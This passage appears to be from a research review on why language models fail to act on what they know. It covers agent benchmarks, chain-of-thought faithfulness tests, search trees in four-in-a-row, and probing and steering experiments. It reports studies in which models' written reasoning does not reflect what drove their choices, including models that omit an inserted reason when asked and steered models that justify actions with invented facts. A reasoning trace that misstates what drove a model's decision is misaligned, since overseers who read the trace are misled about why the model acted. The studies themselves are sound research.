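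This kind of test reveals little about whether a model acts on what it knows if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the experiment with three buttons and Qwen2.5-7B. The model identified the right button in only 13.7% of moves, and pressed it in 41.6% of those. Random guessing would identify the right button a third of the time, so most of this model's trouble was in identifying the button.

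### Factual questions and an action question

Some researchers use the term more loosely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that writes a correct algorithm but cannot execute it correctly. That would include a model whose arithmetic fails halfway through, even though such a model never works out the right choice. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents in a supply-chain task, separates failures to work out the situation from failures to act on it. It also points out that a fair reference player must not see information hidden from the model, or the model's ignorance would look like a failure to act.

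Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested knowledge and action separately in 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service, tool use, web navigation and coding. For each situation, they asked a model several factual questions and which action to take next. The model answered each question from the same history, without seeing its other answers. The researchers determined the right actions using only what the agent had already seen.

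For example, an agent might have to put a clean mug on a desk. According to its history, it has picked up a mug, carried it to the sink and rinsed it. The factual questions might cover what it is holding, where it is and whether its last action succeeded. The action question lists everything it could do next, and the right choice is to go to the desk.

Seventeen of the eighteen systems in the study write no reasoning, so any gap in them must arise without a chain of thought. Fourteen are "System One" models, which score a list of options in a single pass and return a probability for each. The other three are ordinary open-weight language models with reasoning switched off, for which the researchers measured the probability of each option. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2026, served as a reference.

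These are the results for GPT-6.1 and five of the fast systems:

| System | Right action | All facts right | Errors made with all facts right | Wrong action when all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 81.1% | 88.8% | 80.9% | 17.2% |
| Eikos-27B | 79.5% | 85.0% | 77.7% | 18.7% |
| JEV | 76.3% | 83.3% | 73.1% | 20.8% |
| Torchcast-27B | 67.8% | 85.8% | 78.7% | 29.5% |
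| Kev-9B | 62.6% | 60.0% | 49.2% | 30.7% |

For the six most accurate models, including GPT-6.1, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where they had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that this is "the characteristic failure of strong" models.

That conclusion relies too much on the fourth column. As a model misreads fewer facts, the share of its errors that follow a correct reading rises, and it would be 100% for a model that never misread anything. When all the facts were right, GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action about a third as often as Kev-9B, even though it looks much worse by this measure.

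The high shares are also close to what accurate reading alone would produce. JEV, a commercial System One model, had all the facts right in 83.3% of situations. If correct reading had no effect on its actions, about 83% of its errors would fall in those situations. The actual figure was lower, at 73.1%, because correct reading made a correct action more likely. The same is true of every system in the table. The last column better measures how often a model fails to act on what it has read.

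The six most accurate systems still chose a right action 62–70% of the time when they got at least one fact wrong, presumably because the fact often did not matter. On the coding tasks, JEV chose correctly in all 300 test situations but answered only 85.2% of the factual questions correctly.

### How serious the errors were

Even GPT-6.1's 10.5% is probably too high, because some of its "wrong" actions were as good as the listed ones. In the three simulated environments, the researchers searched ahead to find out how much worse each wrong action was than the best one. When GPT-6.1 had all the facts right but chose an action marked wrong, that action was optimal 34% of the time in the household simulation, 64% in a grid world and 96% in a cooking game.

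GPT-6.1's customer-service errors are also debatable. When the reference action was to make a change that the customer had usually just confirmed, GPT-6.1 instead wrote back to the customer 16.7% of the time and looked something up again another 5.3% of the time. These two responses accounted for 80% of its errors in that setting. Whether an extra check is a mistake depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a wrong change to someone's account.

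In the household simulation, 86–90% of the fast systems' errors added at most one extra step. In the cooking game, 6% of errors that followed a correct reading made the task impossible to complete, compared with 20% of errors that followed a misread fact.

The errors also clustered. In 141 situations, fourteen of the fast systems all got every fact right but chose the wrong action. If each system's errors had been scattered at random among similar situations, all fourteen would never have failed on the same one. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141. Something about these situations makes them hard, but shared failures could also arise where the factual questions omit something important or the reference is too strict.

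In a more direct test, the researchers changed one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Gemma-4-31B and two other systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22–57% of 83 matched cases. Eikos-27B changed its action in 72%. Because each system faced both versions of the same case, these failures are much harder to explain as a side effect of accurate reading.

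### Whether the facts settle the action

A model can answer every question correctly and still lack a fact it needs to choose the right action. In the mug example, none of the three questions covers whether the mug is clean. If the agent had just arrived at the sink with a dirty mug, the correct answers would be the same, but the right action would be to wash it.

Li and colleagues turned this into a test that doesn't involve a model. Let G(s) be the set of right actions in situation s. They take all the situations that share the same goal, rules and correct answers, and check whether at least one action is right in every one of them:

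G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅

If no single action is right in every situation consistent with the answers, the answers cannot settle what to do. The situations must be checked together rather than in pairs. Suppose the right actions are A or B in one situation, B or C in another, and A or C in a third. Every pair has a right action in common, but no action is right in all three. Passing this test shows that the facts are sufficient, but the model may still not use them. In real data, researchers can rarely list every possible situation, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the questions cover everything needed for the decision.

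The researchers therefore built 1,200 situations in which the answers always determine the action. Each has four numbered rules and a default action, and the model must apply the first rule whose condition holds. An invented list might begin: "If the item arrived damaged, send a replacement. If the order is more than 30 days old, refuse the return." A customer with a damaged item from an old order should get a replacement, because that rule comes first. The history also includes true facts that suggest other actions but are irrelevant to the rules.

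JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only the list of facts, but only 79.1% of the time when given the full history. It could read the facts and apply the rules, but often failed when it had to do both at once. In half of its 251 errors, it applied a later rule whose condition was also true. In another 103, it acted on an irrelevant fact, and in the remaining 23, it used the default when a rule applied.

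This weakness was common among the fast systems but not universal. Gemma-4-31B was right 99.1% of the time when given the full history. SimpleJev-27B, another System One model, was right only 55.1% of the time, although it too was perfect when given just the facts. Clef-27B's main problem was distraction by irrelevant facts, and removing them raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points.

GPT-6.1 was right 92.8% of the time and made a different kind of error. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, or about 2% of the 1,200 situations. Most of the other errors came from misreading. So in the test where the facts were certainly enough to choose the right action, the reasoning model seldom failed to act on what it had read. This is hard to reconcile with the view that such failures are typical of strong models.

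### Combining the answers in code

If a system can read the facts but not combine them, a program can do the combining. Li and colleagues tried two versions of this idea. In one, they added the model's own answers to the history and asked for an action again. In the other, ordinary code took those answers and applied the first rule whose condition held. These are the shares of right actions:

| System | History alone | History plus own answers | Own answers combined in code |
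|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Clef-27B | 59.3% | 74.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4% | 76.7% | 96.5% |

The code added no information about the situation, so the improvement must come from applying the rules properly. The most striking results are Clef-27B's, because its own answers contained everything it needed to choose correctly every time. The benefit also depends on accurate reading. Adding GPT-6.1's own answers barely raised its score, from 92.8% to 93.1%, because they repeated its misreadings.

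This method works only if someone can write down the rule. A poker program can easily compare equity with pot odds, but no short list of rules is enough to play a whole hand well. In 2,783 situations from the original benchmark, even supplying the correct answers to the factual questions raised accuracy by only 3 to 7 percentage points for most of the fast systems, and by 1.3 for GPT-6.1. Choosing correctly often required something the questions did not cover.

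In the household simulation, JEV sometimes went wrong because it lacked a plan. It chose correctly in 71.6% of 644 situations. Giving it more relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while giving it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to the sink, raised it by 16.3. When asked to name the sub-goal, JEV was right only two thirds of the time.

In 41% of JEV's errors there, it had all the facts right but the sub-goal wrong, so it had not correctly identified what to do next. In another 37%, it had both the facts and the sub-goal right but still chose a wrong action. These cases, about one in ten of all 644 situations, fit the idea of a knowing–doing gap much better.

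Extra information can make choices worse, even when it is correct. In situations where Gemma-4-31B had already seen one of the objects it needed but not another, its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 34.1% when it was also given a list of correct facts, including the places it had not yet searched. With the list, it tended to go searching instead of fetching the object it had seen.

### Knowing what someone else thinks

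A similar gap appears when the relevant knowledge is about other people. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A poker player uses it to infer what an opponent might hold, but the inference helps only if it affects how the player bets.

Theory-of-mind tests traditionally ask directly about a character's belief. In one story, Owen wrongly believes that a suit is in a cupboard, and the model must say where he will look for it. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023) turns such stories into decisions. The model is also given each character's plans and must choose whom to help by telling them where the object is. Owen is the right choice because he will soon need the suit and would look in the wrong place.

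*Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* introduces a broader test, the Theory of Mind-to-Action benchmark (2026), which covers cooperative and competitive situations. It finds that models can correctly infer what others think and then choose actions that do not fit those inferences. It proposes making the model explicitly analyse the other people's mental states before it decides. That may help when the model would otherwise overlook them, but the bandit results show that a model can write out a correct analysis just before its choice and still not act on it.

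Other benchmarks also test how models use their inferences. *SimpleToM* asks models to infer a person's mental state, predict what the person will do and judge whether an observed action makes sense. *EnactToM*, by Juneja, Lu and colleagues, has 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household where agents have private information and limited communication. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, or answering questions about beliefs, from functional theory of mind, or acting well on them.

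A model may know one fact relevant to a decision and still choose wrongly because it missed another. For example, it may know that Owen is wrong about the suit but overlook that he needs it soon, and so help someone else. That would be a gap in its knowledge, but a test that covered only Owen's belief would record it as a failure to act on what it knew.

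## Written reasoning that does not determine the decision

Even when a model has the right facts and chooses well, its written reasoning may not have influenced the choice. Researchers test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the choice changes. In these experiments, the reasoning often does affect the choice, but some of its most impressive parts, such as long lines of lookahead in a board game, may have very little effect.

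### Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

The question can influence the answer directly, without going through the written reasoning, so an experimenter keeps the question fixed and edits only the trace. The effect of a passage on an action is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(action | question, original trace) − P(action | question, edited trace)

Suppose a poker model calls 97% of the time after its own reasoning, but only 20% of the time when an experimenter removes its equity estimate from that reasoning. The estimate raises the probability of a call by 77 percentage points. If the model still calls 97% of the time without the estimate, the estimate makes no difference to that probability, at least with the rest of the reasoning in place.

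Much of the method comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took chains of thought, about four sentences long on average, that an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters had written for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They then tried four kinds of edit:

- They cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for the answer.
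- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots, which gave the model extra tokens to process but no content.
- They had another model reword part of the chain.

One question says that 30% of a fictional population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the edit clearly affected the model's answer. The model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was closer to 6%.

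The effect of the written reasoning varied widely by task. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, and accuracy was 43% with it and 28% without. On three sets of science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model scored 96% on the easiest of these sets with or without it.

Written reasoning can also change a model's answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, the answers depended on the chain of thought more than they did on any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

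The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a chain came from its content and not just from the extra computation. Rewording the chain also made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording did not encode useful hidden information. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the large model, probably because the large model could already answer more of the questions without it.

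### Inserted reasons and missing steps

More recent reasoning models also respond to changes in their traces. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three such models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the normal answers. The researchers then inserted a sentence giving a reason to avoid Einstein into the reasoning, and let the model continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

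Across 50 such requests, the rate at which the expected item appeared fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the inserted reason. The inserted reasons affected DeepSeek-R1 less than they affected two Qwen3 models. When the researchers asked about the omission, the models rarely mentioned the inserted reason.

This shows that text in a trace can cause a choice, but because the inserted sentence was practically an order, it is weaker evidence that a model's ordinary arguments drive its decisions. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that edits made from outside the model had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks. They recommend resampling, in which the model itself rewrites everything after a given point many times and the experimenter compares the versions that contain an idea with those that don't.

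Resampling also accounts for the fact that the model might write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which simple deletion does not. Macar and colleagues count how many rewrites it takes to get rid of an idea, and measure its effect only once it is completely gone.

Deleting a step to test its importance can understate that importance, even if the model writes nothing new. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing or altering one step often made little difference, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. If a poker trace gives the equity as 0.40 in three places, deleting one mention probably won't change the move, even though the equity may have determined it.

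### Search trees in four-in-a-row

These problems matter for *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of whether models use the lookahead they write. The researchers had 27 models play four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board and the first to line up four wins. They chose it partly because it is probably less common in training data than chess, so models can rely less on memory.

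Every pair of models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The developers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provide only summaries of the reasoning. The researchers therefore analysed the reasoning of the other 14, which produced 9,696 complete traces. Most of these 14 models are open-weight models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree, a branching record of the moves the model considered. The first level holds the model's possible moves, the second holds the opponent's replies, and so on. If a model wrote, "I could play in the centre, and then they would block on the left or the right," its tree would have one first move with two replies.

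On 140 traces that a person had also converted by hand, GPT-5's trees were 96% similar to the human ones on average, and 75% were identical. GPT-5 missed about 3% of the moves at the first level and 16% at the fourth, but it also added spurious moves at similar rates, so it did not make the trees systematically shallower.

Models with larger search trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, also searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that search improves play, since only the effort setting changed. But higher effort also gives a model more opportunity to read the board correctly, so the extra search may not explain all of the improvement.

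The number of first moves a model considered (breadth) predicted its win rate. Adding the length of its longest line (depth) did not improve the prediction, so the researchers found no evidence that deeper lines helped. However, they had only 14 models, and breadth and depth rose together across them, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 half-moves. For people, the researchers cite a depth of 4 to 6 from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). That figure is not directly comparable because it was inferred from the players' moves rather than from their thoughts. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a program to the moves and measured how far ahead the program searched. The players reported looking less far ahead, and the estimate was lower with a version of the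 program that stopped searching once its choice was unlikely to change.

### Two models of how a move is chosen

To find out whether the language models used their lookahead, Chen and colleagues compared simple mathematical models of how a player might choose a move from a search tree. Each model scores positions on features such as two or three pieces in a row. The full-tree model scores the positions at the end of every line and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. The myopic model scores only the position right after each first move.

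Take an invented position in which a language model considers three moves and two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the language model:

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 or 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 5 or 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 or 2 | 2 |

The full-tree model ranks B first because the opponent would choose the reply that leaves the lower score, while the short-sighted model ranks A first because A looks best before the opponent replies.

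Both mathematical models turn their values into probabilities:

P(move) = e^value / sum of e^value over all the moves considered

The short-sighted model gives A a probability of 71%, and the full-tree model 9%. If the language model plays A, this is evidence that it did not use the replies it had written down. The researchers fitted the feature weights to each language model's moves, then checked which mathematical model made those moves more probable.

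The short-sighted model did better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, while the full-tree model alone was right on 512. A third version mixed the two with a weight γ, where 0 means ignoring the replies and 1 means relying on them completely. The best γ was close to 0 for every language model.

With a more general set of features, γ was zero for ten of the language models but 0.21 to 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B, so the paper's claim that the models ignore deep lookahead "entirely" is probably too strong for those three.

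The comparison may also be somewhat biased against the full-tree model. Suppose the language model considered moves A, B and C but wrote out replies only to A. The full-tree model would then compare A after the opponent's best reply with B and C before any reply, which makes A look worse. Language models may well examine most closely the move they are about to play, and the full-tree model would then tend to underrate that move. The fitted weights can correct only part of this bias, by letting threats count differently depending on whose turn it is.

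### Removing branches from the trace

Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of the text directly in three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace by its purpose and by the moves it discussed. The researchers removed some paragraphs, gave the model its shortened reasoning and made it submit a move at once, without room to think again. These are the shares of moves that changed in each model:

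| Edit to the trace | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the final decision and the largest rejected branch | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Remove the final decision and the chosen branch | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Then restore paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Then also restore paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

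Removing only the final decision from the written reasoning changed at most 2.1% of moves. Cutting the discussion of the chosen move changed the move far more often than cutting the discussion of a rejected one. Even so, the models still made the same move 40% to 68% of the time without the discussion of the chosen move. Other paragraphs may have indicated the move, or the models may have found it from the board alone.

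Restoring the shallow paragraphs brought back nearly all the moves, and restoring the replies as well added at most 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each move drives the choice and that the deeper lookahead has a negligible effect.

However, a shallow paragraph can contain the result of a deep search. Suppose a model writes three paragraphs about a move in the centre. In the first, it proposes the move. In the second, it works out that if the opponent blocks on the left, it can create two threats at once, and the opponent can stop only one. In the third, it concludes that the move is very strong. The third paragraph counts as shallow because it mentions only a first move, but its conclusion depends on the second. Deleting the second paragraph would then remove the analysis but leave its result.

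The editing rules allow this. The researchers always removed the final decision, but they restored any other paragraph from the chosen branch that mentioned only first moves, apparently including verdicts on that branch and comparisons with other moves. The problem is worth taking seriously because *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a finished chain tend to read the answer from its text instead of retracing the steps. Yet when the models in that study wrote their own chains, after the first step they could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

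The pruning results therefore show that the deep paragraphs are unnecessary once their conclusions have been written down, but those paragraphs may still have helped produce the conclusions. A better test would change the deep line so that it ends in a loss, delete everything after it, and have the model write the rest again. If the verdict stayed the same, that would show the lookahead didn't affect it. The short-sighted model's better fit suggests that the verdicts often don't depend on the deeper lines, but this evidence relies on the researchers' scoring of the positions.

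### When ignoring lookahead makes sense

If the models do ignore their lookahead, doing so could be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's imagined positions may become so unreliable after a few moves that using them would do more harm than good. The chess experiments support this, since even strong models' imagined lines stopped matching the board.

The example with three moves shows how unreliable the lookahead would have to be. Suppose the scores after the replies are correct with probability q, and otherwise the score right after the move is the best available estimate. The expected values of the two leading moves are:

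A: 5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q

B: 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q

A is better whenever q is below one third, so a player that trusts its lookahead less than that should play A, even after writing out the reply that makes A look bad. Chen and colleagues did not measure how accurate the deeper positions were, so nobody knows whether the models' distrust would be justified.

They also offer explanations that point to flaws in the model or its training. A model may be bad at carrying values back from the end of a long line, or training may have taught it to react to obvious threats instead. Training may also do little to discourage a model from writing analysis that it does not use.

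The contrast with people is less sharp than the paper suggests when it says that human expertise in this game comes mainly from deeper search. In the experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues, players improved by 90 Elo points over five sessions, and the researchers attributed 46 of those points to fewer lapses of attention and 36 to deeper planning. In another of their experiments, people who had more time per move planned more deeply but did not play better.

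### Decisions that form before the reasoning

A model might also favour an action before it writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in two small open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools, and had to decide whether to use one.

The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a tool. The probes could already do this just before the first word of reasoning. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, they ranked a random case of tool use above a random case without it more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their predictions at that point matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time.

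A probe may predict a model's choice accurately even if the model has not yet decided. For example, if someone asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, that mismatch makes it likely that the model will not use the tool. The probe may have detected that the tool was unsuitable, which is a reason for the decision rather than the decision itself.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered the models by changing their internal activity. They calculated the average activity before cases of tool use, subtracted the average before other cases, and added a multiple of the difference:

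steered activity = original activity + α × (average with tool use − average without)

A positive α steers the model towards using a tool, and a negative α steers it away. According to the paper's summary, steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions. In the detailed results, it reversed 11% to 79% at the strongest settings and as few as 2% at weaker ones. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed none.

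In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it still noted that the tool only adjusted volume, but then reasoned that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so. Two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B use a tool on one benchmark. In 53 of these, they found that the new reasoning justified the action with invented facts or intentions.

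The researchers interpret such cases as evidence that the reasoning rationalises a decision the model has already made. The experiment does not quite establish this, because they kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning and its action, not just before it began. The steering could have changed the reasoning, which could then have changed the action.

Some of the results fit better with the explanation that the written reasoning influences the decision. At the strongest setting on the same benchmark, steering towards a tool reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned and 29% when it did not. If the written reasoning had no influence, the two rates might be similar, although reasoning also adds more steered tokens, which could explain the difference. The researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the reasoning written under steering to an unsteered model.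 If that model also set the volume to 100, the text would be enough to cause the action.

### Early answers to easy questions

Whether a model settles its answer early depends partly on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, which contains mostly recall questions, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult graduate-level science questions. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer by using a probe to read the model's internal activity, prompting the model to force an immediate answer, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report whether it indicated an answer.

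On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the text indicated an answer. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the text continues as if the question were still open.

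On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance, and DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its internal activity at about the same rate as from its text. Much of the reasoning on hard questions therefore seems to help the model reach its answer, although GPT-OSS-120B showed a larger difference between activity and text even on this benchmark.

A model's answer can also become fixed partway through its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) truncated reasoning traces after each sentence and found that a single sentence often took the model from no clear answer to its final one. They included only traces in which reasoning had clearly helped. Gemma 4 26B's answer was typically fixed after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B's after 43–68%.

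The text before that point affected the answer more than the text after it. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning up to that sentence, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers in the later text. With half the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for the earlier text and 72% for the later text. The paper describes the later text as having "little to no impact", but the answer changed in 28% of runs when half of its numbers were altered, which suggests that errors there can still affect the answer.

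A model that settles on an answer early can still be right, for example when the question is easy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, they skipped 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original performance.

The rest of the trace can still be useful as a check. On a question about printing part of a Python list, DeepSeek-R1 first reasoned towards an answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. The model then revised its reasoning to account for the question being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. Stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

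Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has settled on a conclusion, may still describe the decision faithfully. If a model blocks a square because the opponent has three in a row, and then gives that as its reason, the explanation is true even though deleting it would not change the move.

An early decision does the most harm when the model finds a good objection while reasoning and then ignores it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes this pattern in an open-weight model. Its reasoning was often sound and took account of the premises, but its answer followed an earlier commitment, so a reader who checked only the reasoning would find little wrong.

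## Information inside the model that does not reach the action

A model may choose an action before its text gives a reason for it, so researchers also examine the model's internal activity. This activity often contains the information the model would need to choose a better action. Showing that the model had this information and failed to use it is harder, because the usual tool for finding information does not show whether the model uses it.

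### What a probe measures

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probes described earlier make their predictions from these numbers. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

To test whether a poker model's activity contains information about an opponent's hidden card, researchers can record activations from thousands of hands in which they know the card. They then adjust a probe's weights until its score separates high cards from low ones, and test the probe on new hands. If the probe does well on those, the activity contains enough information for at least a good guess at whether the card is high or low.

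A model may not use information that can be decoded from its internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that such information can be left over from earlier processing and never accessed again. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. A model must answer 0 or 1, and its activity contains the correct answer, Z. It gives the answer 0 a score of 0 and the answer 1 a score of Z − 2, then picks the answer with the higher score. The second score is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Both are below 0, so the model always answers 0, even though anyone who could see the second score would know the correct answer.

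A probe can also succeed by relying on something correlated with the fact, a problem discussed in *Beyond Decodability* (2026). The earlier probes for tool use may have done this. Finding out what the model uses therefore requires an intervention such as steering. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and removed groups of them from the model's activity. The features most closely aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones the model's behaviour depended on.

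### Hidden facts in three games

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They used three kinds of game:

- In the matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model must infer from up to 30 past rounds.
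- The poker game is a larger version of Kuhn poker, the game with a king, a queen and a jack described earlier. It has three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players see a secret word. Each player says one related word, and the fourth player tries to blend in before everyone votes on who it is.

The researchers call a probe's estimate of a hidden fact the model's internal belief. They compared it with the model's verbal belief, which is its answer when asked directly. The internal beliefs were more accurate for four of the five facts tested: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The verbal beliefs were more accurate for the secret word. The researchers could not train an ordinary probe for that fact, so they compared the model's activity with its stored representation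 of each word.

This comparison favours the probes somewhat. The researchers trained them on many games with the answers supplied, while the model had to answer without training or written reasoning. A probe might also work out the fact itself from simpler information. To check this, the researchers gave a linear predictor the raw payoffs and history from Llama's games. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's probabilities, which require little more than counting. But it did no better than chance on the equilibrium, where the probe did much better, so Llama must have done part of that calculation.

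### More steps of inference

The internal beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several inferences. In one set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types. In the simplest version, the prompt gave each type's probabilities, and probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It was no higher, and sometimes close to chance, when the model had to work out each type's probabilities from that type's payoffs.

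The first drop looks like a real failure. The coloured rounds can provide more evidence about the opponent, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in a scratchpad, did better with those rounds than without them.

The results for the payoff version are harder to interpret because the two types may be harder to tell apart. In the paper's example prompts, the types play A 28% and 63% of the time in the simplest version. In the payoff version, they play A about 51% and 70% of the time in equilibrium. After 15 rounds, the best possible guess of the type would be right about 92% of the time in the simplest version and 78% in the payoff version.

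The models' moves were best in the payoff version, even though the opponent's type was hardest to decode there. Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, and Qwen3 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen moves based on the history and payoffs without identifying the type. The design may also have contributed, because an opponent at equilibrium often makes both of the other player's moves equally good, as both types do in the example prompt. Sobotka and colleagues do not say how they scored such ties.

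The models also updated their internal beliefs less accurately as games went on. If one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, then seeing an A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual updates and the correct ones was less than half its initial value.

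### From the decoded belief to the move

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated how well a player would do if it always used the probe's estimate of the opponent to choose the move with the higher expected payoff. This player would earn more than the language model in about 95% of matrix games.

That percentage counts every gain, however small. The researchers scored each model on the probabilities it gave to both moves, so a model that gave 99% to the better move would still score slightly below a player who always chose it. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama covered 34.4% of the distance between random choice and the best possible play, the same as a player who chose the better of two moves about 67% of the time when the stakes are equal. Acting on the decoded belief would have covered about 97.5%.

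The probe may have partly computed the opponent's probabilities itself instead of just reading them from the model, because they are the one fact that a predictor could estimate almost as well from the raw history. But the models' verbal beliefs, which do not involve a probe, showed the same pattern. A model could state an estimate of the opponent that supported a better move than the one it chose in a separate query.

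A failure to use beliefs does not explain all of this shortfall. In half of all two-move games with random payoffs, one move is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's own example, B is always better. If the opponent plays A, the model earns 9.6 points with B and 4.2 with A. If the opponent plays B, it earns 7.9 with B and 4.4 with A. A model that chooses A here has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. The paper does not report results for these games separately.

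Llama also favoured the move labelled A, regardless of the opponent. It often gave the best move a probability above 90% when that move was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. The preference still followed the letter A when the researchers listed B first.

To test whether the internal beliefs affected the moves, the researchers steered the models by adding the probe's weights to their activations. They checked whether a model's choices moved towards those it would make if the new belief were true. In the matrix games, this happened in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was about chance for GPT-OSS-20B in poker and for all three models in The Chameleon, where the steering relied on the weaker method used for secret words.

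A weak effect could mean that the moves depend little on the belief, or that they depend on a different part of the model's activity than the probe reads. Sobotka and colleagues argue that even in the second case the model fails to use available information, since it holds an accurate estimate in a form that later layers can easily read. That is a reasonable description of the result, but it doesn't establish the cause.

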